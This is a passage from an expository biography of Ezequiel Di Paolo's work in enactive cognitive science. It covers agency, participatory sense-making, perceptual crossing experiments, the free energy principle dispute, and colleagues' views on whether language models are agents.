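S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the agent and environment affect each other under a set of conditions, Q. In the third, the agent temporarily changes some of those conditions, p, which breaks the symmetry. The diver's muscles do this at the moment of the jump, then gravity takes over. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the formula is incomplete, because what counts as a condition and what counts as a variable may depend on how one describes the system.

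*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that the system generates. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they don't succeed or fail by any standard of that person's. Warmth from its mother is good for a kitten by the kitten's own standards, but the mother is the source of the interaction. A bacterium that swims towards sugar because of the state of its metabolism meets all three conditions.

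A thermostat changes the conditions of its interaction with the room by switching the heating on and off, which arguably gives it a weak form of asymmetry. It lacks individuality, because its manufacturer assembled it and its parts don't need each other to persist. It also lacks normativity, because the householder sets the temperature and a cold room does the thermostat no harm.

The light-seeking robot comes closer to being an agent. It steers itself, and its neural activity returns to a certain range, so it has at least an internal standard. But the experimenter chose that standard, and leaving the range doesn't threaten a neuron's existence. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that people usually call robots agents because the robots' parts are physically joined and their performance is useful to an observer. A robot that recharged its own battery would have a better claim to agency, but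 it would still fall short because a flat battery would leave it intact and someone could recharge it later.

This verdict applies to current robots and does not rule out artificial agents. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that patterns of neural activity, sensorimotor loops or social habits could also form autonomous networks. Two years earlier, Di Paolo and Iizuka had called it an open question whether such higher identities are possible without physical self-construction. If a precarious habit is enough, a robot with a durable metal body could in principle have concerns of its own, and Jonas's example of metabolism would be only the clearest case. Barandiaran (2025) continues this work in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, tracing agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy.

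### Participatory sense-making

If autonomy can arise outside metabolism, it might also arise between people. Di Paolo developed this idea with Hanne De Jaegher, a philosopher at Sussex who became his closest collaborator on social questions. Psychologists at the time mostly explained social understanding as a process within an individual, who works out what others think by applying a theory of mind or by simulating them. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) likens this approach to *Rear Window*, the Hitchcock film in which a man watches his neighbours from across a courtyard. De Jaegher and Di Paolo wanted to begin instead with people engaged with each other.

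A 1985 experiment illustrates the importance of a partner's responses, which the individual view leaves out. Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had mothers and babies interact over a double video link, then replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the same session. The babies became upset, although the recorded mother was as expressive as the live one, but she no longer responded to them. Di Paolo's acoustic agents had likewise failed to entrain with a beacon that reproduced a partner's signals.

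This kind of coordination does not require much intelligence. Pendulum clocks on the same wall synchronise through tiny vibrations, and people who swing pendulums while looking at each other tend to swing them in time, even when asked not to. It also does not have to be perfect. An adult and a child walking together keep together by sometimes slowing down or skipping a step.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction by two conditions. First, at least two autonomous agents must regulate their coupling with each other so that the interaction acquires its own autonomous organisation. Second, the agents must remain autonomous throughout, although the interaction may widen or narrow what they can do. This second condition excludes cases in which one person moves another about like an object.

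Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Each steps aside to let the other pass, but both step to the same side, then both correct to the other, and so on. Each attempt to end the interaction leads to another, so for a few seconds the encounter sustains itself even though neither person wants it to continue. Someone who knew only what each person wanted would not predict this.

Participatory sense-making is the process in which people change one another's sense-making through an interaction that gains a dynamic of its own. It ranges from slight adjustments, such as one person's gesture directing another's attention, to meanings that neither could have produced alone. The corridor example shows only that an interaction can have its own dynamic, and is a weaker example of shared meaning. Its "autonomy" is also weaker than a cell's, because the pattern usually collapses within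 seconds and does little to sustain itself.

### Perceptual crossing

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart in France devised a better test, based on a minimal social encounter. Two blindfolded people in separate rooms each moved a cursor along the same virtual line, which was 600 pixels long and joined at the ends to form a loop. Participants felt a tap on the finger whenever their cursor touched the partner's cursor, a fixed object, or a lure that copied the partner's movements exactly from 50 pixels away. All three were the same size and felt the same, but when one participant touched the other's lure, the other felt nothing. The participants' task was to click when they met the partner's cursor.

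About 66 per cent of the clicks were on the partner, 23 per cent on the lure and 11 per cent on the fixed object. Participants clicked on the partner more because they met the partner more. The partner accounted for 52 per cent of all contacts, against 15 per cent for the lure and 33 per cent for the fixed object. Relative to the number of contacts, participants were no more likely to click on the partner than on the lure, so the higher share of clicks is not in itself evidence that they could tell a responsive partner from an unresponsive copy. A person who feels a tap tends to turn back and cross the same spot again. When two cursors meet, both people feel a tap and turn back, so the contact continues. When someone meets a lure, only that person turns back, while the other moves on and takes the lure along.

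In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency or Stability of Interaction?* (2008), Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka evolved simulated agents for the same task. Pairs of agents settled into crossing each other back and forth, while contact with a lure soon broke down. This confirmed that agents could distinguish a partner from a lure through the stability of mutual contact, without a module for detecting responsiveness.

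The agents had more trouble with the fixed object than with the lure, a difficulty that the human results had not made obvious. Scanning a fixed object back and forth produces much the same pattern of contacts as crossing a partner who is doing the same. The agents told the two apart by how long each contact lasted. Two cursors moving in opposite directions pass each other quickly, so a partner seems smaller than a fixed object of the same size, and a small enough fixed object could fool the agents. The model also suggested that delays between sensing and moving affect the task, which experimenters can test in people.

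De Jaegher, Di Paolo and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher argued in 2010 that interaction can be part of social cognition itself, not only the setting in which it occurs. The perceptual crossing experiment supports this for one narrow ability, telling a partner from a lure, because that distinction depends on a property of the pair of participants. The individuals still contribute, since they have to turn back after a tap and distinguish moving things from fixed ones. The experiment also doesn't establish that they experienced the partner as another person.

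### Where the mind is

Michael Wheeler, whose seminar had introduced COGS students to autopoiesis, raised a serious objection to making life the basis of mind. He argued that it is incompatible with the extended mind, a hypothesis that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers put forward in 1998. According to their parity principle, if a process would count as cognitive inside the head, an equivalent process outside it should count too. In their best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease named Otto relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, so they count the notebook as part of his mind. Enactivists hold that life and mind coincide, and Wheeler argued that because a living system ends at its membrane, the mind must end there too. Anyone who finds the extended mind plausible then has a reason to reject the enactive approach.

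Di Paolo answered in "Extended life" (*Topoi*, 2009). Some aquatic insects breathe underwater from a bubble of air carried on their bodies. The bubble takes in oxygen from the water, which lets the insect stay under far longer than it otherwise could. The insect's metabolism does not produce the bubble, but the insect regulates its life through it. Living things therefore already depend on structures beyond their membranes to stay alive. Di Paolo also holds that sense-making has no location, inside the skin or outside it, because it is a relation between an agent and its world.

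In the slides for his talk *Extended Life*, Di Paolo agrees with Wheeler that the two views are incompatible, but says Wheeler is right "for the wrong reasons". Di Paolo objects to the parity principle itself, because anyone who applies it has to ignore the skull when deciding what is cognitive, and then use what happens inside the skull as the standard. Without an independent account of what makes a process cognitive, and whose process it is, the principle cannot settle any case. Wheeler also thinks the principle needs such an account, but he would look for it in functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. For Di Paolo, functionalism leaves out precariousness, because the risk of ceasing to exist is not one of the functions a system performs.

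The reply rebuts the charge that enactivists confine the mind within a membrane, but it is less clear what they should conclude about Otto. Under the criterion in *Defining Agency*, a process belongs to an agent if it depends on other processes in the network and helps to sustain them. Otto's notebook would not qualify, since it stays intact when nobody uses it, but his habit of consulting it might.

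## Research professor in the Basque Country, from 2009

In 2009 Di Paolo left Sussex for San Sebastián, where he became an Ikerbasque Research Professor at the University of the Basque Country. Ikerbasque funds permanent research posts at Basque institutions, and his is full-time. He joined IAS-Research, the university's Centre for Life, Mind and Society. He already knew its members, having been a co-investigator from December 2005 to December 2008 on a joint project with the university, "Información, Autonomía y Sistemas", whose initials the group shares. Barandiaran had also studied at both universities, earning a master's degree from Sussex and a doctorate from the Basque university. IAS-Research also lists Di Paolo as a visiting professor at the CCNR in Sussex.

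The first book of these years was *Enaction* (2010), a collection he edited with Olivier Gapenne and John Stewart, one of the designers of the perceptual crossing experiment. It presents enaction as a new paradigm for cognitive science. Di Paolo's chapter, written with Rohde and De Jaegher, builds the approach from five connected ideas: autonomy, sense-making, emergence, embodiment and experience. It then moves from the values of a single organism to social interaction and play. Play tests the theory because people at play follow norms they make up as they go, rather than norms of survival.

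### Learning to perceive

Di Paolo was a principal investigator in two four-year projects funded by the European Union. One of them, Extending Sensorimotor Contingencies to Cognition (eSMCs), ran from January 2011 to December 2014. A sensorimotor contingency is a regular way in which sensation changes with movement, such as an object looking larger as you walk towards it. According to the sensorimotor approach, to perceive is to have practical mastery of such regularities. Thomas Buhrmann, who had evolved a robot arm at Sussex, worked on the project as a postdoctoral researcher.

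The approach had few formal definitions, so in 2013 Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran distinguished four meanings of "contingency". The broadest covers every way in which an agent's sensations would change if it moved, whether or not it ever moves that way. The second covers only the paths that the agent takes, given its own internal dynamics. The third covers only the reliable patterns that help the agent do something, and the fourth covers the organisation of these patterns into strategies that can be better or worse.

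The approach also faces an old paradox. If perceiving something requires mastery of its contingencies, it is hard to see how anyone could learn to perceive something new. Di Paolo and colleagues answered in 2014 with the psychologist Jean Piaget's theory of equilibration, restated in terms of dynamical systems. An agent uses the sensorimotor schemes it already has, and when one fails, the agent changes until it can cope again. It doesn't need to understand the new thing beforehand, because the failure of an old scheme is enough to start the change. This process resembles Ashby's second feedback loop. As with the robot with swapped eyes, an agent may settle into a stable way of acting that serves it badly.

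*Sensorimotor Life* (2017), by Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran, turns this account of learning into a theory of agency. A person's schemes support one another and group into activities, such as cooking or driving. If the network of schemes sustains itself through use, it is autonomous in Varela's sense, and the authors call this sensorimotor agency. It is their answer to a question Di Paolo had left open in his work on robots, whether habits can form a self-sustaining identity above metabolism. They also describe a "zero-mode", in which a person is between activities and not committed to any, like someone who walks into the kitchen and cannot remember why.

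People with locked-in syndrome are a difficult case for theories that tie the mind to movement, because they are almost completely paralysed but can still think. Miriam Kyselo and Di Paolo argued in 2014 that the enactive approach can account for them, since it identifies the body with an autonomous system rather than with the ability to move. Their argument works best for people who became paralysed after a lifetime of physical action. It works less well as a defence of the claim that perceiving consists in exercising sensorimotor skills.

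Di Paolo also returned to sensory inversion, now with human participants. He and colleagues including Fernando Bermejo studied how people learn to locate sounds when their left and right positions are reversed, and published the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2020.

### From interaction to language

The other European project, Towards an Embodied Science of Intersubjectivity (TESIS), was a training network for young researchers that ran from March 2011 to February 2015. Di Paolo coordinated the training, and the network took up the work on participatory sense-making. In 2012 he and De Jaegher proposed the interactive brain hypothesis, according to which the brain mechanisms people use to understand others depend on social interaction to develop and often still depend on it to work. In 2016 they debated the hypothesis in print with the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs.

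Many critics accept that the body explains walking and grasping, but object that grammar and abstract thought require internal representations. In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, the philosopher Elena Clare Cuffari and De Jaegher try to explain how bodily coordination can lead to language without such representations. Cognitive linguists had already argued that language is embodied, mainly in the sense that people's bodies constrain how they speak and think. The book proposes that human bodies are themselves linguistic.

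On this account, a person has three kinds of body: an organic body that lives and metabolises, a sensorimotor body that acts and perceives, and an intersubjective body that exists in relations with others. Speaking to Prokop on the podcast Love & Philosophy, Di Paolo cited conflicts between them as evidence. For example, someone may accept a good argument for going on a diet and still reach for the ice cream. The example shows that a person isn't a single unified system, but it doesn't establish that there are three autonomous ones, since two habits can also conflict.

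The book's model of language begins with the "primordial tension of participatory sense-making". People in an interaction have their own aims, but the interaction has a momentum that may conflict with them. Di Paolo's example is wanting a cup of tea in the middle of the interview and putting it off because the conversation is still going. A glance over a partner's shoulder can also look like inattention, leaving the pair to repair the misunderstanding. As people regulate such tensions together, they develop shared ways of doing so. The model proceeds through increasingly complex forms of social agency to recognisably linguistic ones.

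In the book, utterances are bodily acts that position speakers and listeners in relation to one another. Children grow up surrounded by other people's utterances and have to make some of them their own, as when they talk to themselves in a parent's voice. A linguistic body therefore has to build itself out of others while resisting being taken over by them. The model is an argument, not a historical record or a simulation. Its steps show how language could be continuous with interaction, but leave open whether language really developed in this order.

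Lobaccaro and Bacaro's Italian translation, *Corpi linguistici*, appeared in Rome in 2026. In a new introduction dated October 2025, Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher admit that the book is complex. They add that they tried not to assume that the forms of sense-making in their model must be human, hoping the model might also apply to other kinds of linguistic body.

### The dispute over free energy

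By then the enactive approach had a rival, or possibly an ally, in the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle as a theory of the brain and later extended it to living things in general. It starts from surprise, a measure of how improbable an organism's sensory states are under a model of the world. Organisms usually can't calculate surprise directly, but they can reduce a related quantity, free energy:

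F = −ln p(s) + D[q(x) ‖ p(x | s)]

Here s is the organism's sensory state, −ln p(s) is the surprise, and x is the hidden causes of that state. The organism's internal states encode q(x), an estimate of those causes. D measures how far this estimate is from the best one available given s. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its estimate, which corresponds to perception, or by acting to make its sensations less surprising.

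The link to life depends on two further ideas. A Markov blanket is a set of states b that separates internal states μ from external states η statistically:

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

This means that someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. The other idea is a non-equilibrium steady state, in which the system keeps changing but the probability of finding it in any given state stays the same. Friston argued in 2013 that a system with both properties will appear to maintain its own integrity, and he associated this with autopoiesis. Others later claimed that the principle includes the enactive approach or even supersedes it.

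Di Paolo, Thompson and Randall Beer reject these claims in *Laying down a forking path* (2022). Beer, of Indiana University, had used simple models to clarify the concepts of autopoietic theory. Their first objection is that a system can keep its integrity and persist without being autopoietic. A living cell continually regenerates the processes that produce it. A crystal that forms in a saturated solution organises itself and lasts, but it doesn't do this. A system in Friston's steady state has no obvious need to do it either, because Friston assumes that its blanket exists.

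They also deny that a Markov blanket is a statistical version of operational closure, which concerns how processes sustain one another, not what reaches them from outside. Radiation and gravity act directly on the interior of a cell, and the cell can remain operationally closed throughout. The membrane is one of the processes in the closed network rather than its edge. The CRISPR system, which bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, is another of these processes.

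Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer's main objection concerns history. An adaptive organism drifting towards danger changes the conditions of its relation to its surroundings, and so the probabilities of its future states. They conclude that adaptivity is incompatible with remaining in a steady state. This conclusion seems hasty for simple cases, because a modeller can often treat a changing condition as one more variable in a larger system with fixed rules. They reply that a lifetime described this way would consist entirely of routine transitions. Such a description is plausible for a bacterium, but much less so for a person who learns to drive or gives up an old interest, since these change what the person can do at all.

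They don't claim to have proved that the two theories can never be reconciled, and they accept that free energy models can be useful for analysing data. They also say that the situation might change if the principle no longer required a steady state.

*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), which defends the principle, answers critics who say that the principle cannot model path-dependent dynamics. It says that the principle in its most general form requires no steady state. It adds that even when modellers assume one, they can split the system's motion into a part that moves towards more probable states and a path-dependent part, which can be pictured as water circulating in a basin. The first point meets the condition that Di Paolo and his co-authors set, although it leaves open whether the general form can explain anything as specific as an organism's norms. The second does not answer their objection,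 which is about changes to the basin itself, because the water circulates in a basin of fixed shape.

Di Paolo published two further commentaries on the principle in *Physics of Life Reviews* the same year.

### Precariousness

The crystal raises the question of what exactly is fragile about a living thing, which enactivists had mostly answered informally. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction: Precariousness* (2023), Beer and Di Paolo distinguish three kinds of fragility. A whole system may fall apart when something disturbs it, its component processes may stop without the others, and it may need a constant supply of energy and matter. They examine these using a glider from the Game of Life, a mathematical toy in which the cells of a grid turn on and off by fixed rules. The glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid by continually re-creating itself, and a few cells turned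 on in the wrong places can destroy it.

The distinction matters because many things are fragile in only one of these ways. A wine glass breaks easily, but one side of it would still be glass without the other. Enactive autonomy requires the component processes themselves to be fragile.

### Varela again, and the latest work

In 2025, Di Paolo and Thompson published an annotated edition of Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, with introductory essays and about 200 marginal notes that connect the book to Varela's later work and to present-day biology, psychology and neuroscience. Di Paolo told Prokop that autopoietic theory had become too self-enclosed by the late 1970s, and that the book was Varela's departure from it. He added that not everyone would agree.

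His own revision of the theory concerns a conflict between the two parts of autopoiesis, self-production and distinctness from the surroundings. Self-production would be easiest for a completely open cell that could use everything it met as food, but a cell would be most distinct behind a wall that let nothing through, and there it would starve. Di Paolo argues that a cell can satisfy both demands only through adaptivity, which means regulating its exchanges as circumstances change. He had added adaptivity to autopoiesis as a further condition in 2005, and this argument gives a reason for that addition from within the original theory.

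His 2023 paper *F/acts* extends the argument to the relation between organisms and their worlds. It examines interaction, transaction and constitution as ways agent and environment engage with each other. Footnotes2Plato's *Ontologizing Enactivism* (2026), a blog post about the paper, says that it treats constitution as the default, so that neither agent nor environment exists ready-made before they meet. The post also says that Di Paolo was due to speak at the International Whitehead Conference in China in summer 2026. Beavers, which build dams and then raise their young in the altered landscape, make it easy to accept that some organisms help make their worlds, but such examples don't provide enough support for a general claim about what exists.

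The 2025 papers listed under his name on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, return to habits and the body. One compares enactive ideas about habit with Hegel's. Another defines sensorimotor incorporation, by which an external object becomes part of the agent. The definition is meant to cover more than objects that resemble body parts, but not every tool someone uses skilfully. His earlier discussion of Otto's notebook lacked this distinction. Another paper, on Alva Noë's concept of style, is forthcoming in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*.

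### Editorial work

Di Paolo became editor-in-chief of *Adaptive Behavior* in 2009, when he and his predecessor, Peter Todd, wrote a "Farewell and hello" editorial. The Portobello Bookshop gives him that title in its author note for *Sensorimotor Life*, from 2017. The biographical note for his 2025 podcast interview doesn't mention it, so he may have stepped down. Ikerbasque lists him as a member of the board of directors of the International Society of Artificial Life but gives no dates.

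The topics of the special issues he edited changed with his interests. The first, in *Adaptive Behavior* in 2002, was on plasticity and adaptation during a lifetime. In 2004 he edited an issue of *Artificial Life* on Varela's contributions to the field, and in 2009 one of *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* on the social and enactive mind. With De Jaegher he edited a 2014 collection on intersubjectivity for *Frontiers in Psychology*. He and co-editors including the psychologist Marek McGann later brought together enactive and ecological psychology in a collection published as a book in 2021.

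### Colleagues on language models

IAS-Research and PhilPeople list no works by Di Paolo about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several colleagues have applied his concepts to these models and drawn their own conclusions.

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply to language models the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. They argue that a language model lacks individuality, because its own activity doesn't produce it and barely affects it. After training, processing a prompt leaves no trace in the model apart from the text that is fed back as input. They argue that it also lacks normativity, because its goals come from its training and its users, and that it meets the condition of asymmetry only in part, because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions. They call it a "library-that-talks"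 and an interlocutor automaton. But they reject the view that such systems are merely stupid machines, and think that people who work with these systems can acquire a new form of agency.

The paper's remark that agents built on language models score far behind people in tests quickly became outdated, and many such agents now keep records of what they have done. These changes weaken the paper's point about traces more than its overall conclusion, because an agent with a long memory and a demanding task still doesn't have to act to keep existing.

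In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) draw on *Linguistic Bodies* to question whether language is the kind of thing that can be modelled completely. They argue that engineers assume a language is a finished object that data can capture in full. On the enactive view, language is an activity, and text is only part of what it leaves behind. At a job interview, for instance, the candidate's words are one part of handling a situation that already has its own rules and risks. Birhane and McGann find that language models lack embodiment, participation and precariousness. They illustrate the stakes with "algospeak", the altered vocabulary that people use online to get past automated moderation. A model could learn such words from examples, so the case depends on the human users having something to lose.

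*Transforming Agency* and *Large Models of What?* both have to explain how systems with nothing at stake became so good at using language. *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, a reply to a 2024 book chapter by Adam Frank, Thompson and Marcelo Gleiser, presents this as a dilemma. Either language models make sense of things without a living body, or their kind of linguistic competence doesn't require sense-making. The author chooses the first option and calls language models a new, non-biological form of sense-maker, arguing that the second would undermine the claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

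That doesn't follow, because people may do through lived experience what a machine does by other means. Birhane and McGann similarly say that we learn little from an airliner about how hummingbirds fly. But enactivists who choose the second option can no longer treat fluent language as evidence that a speaker has something at stake, and have to look for that evidence in how the speaker maintains itself.
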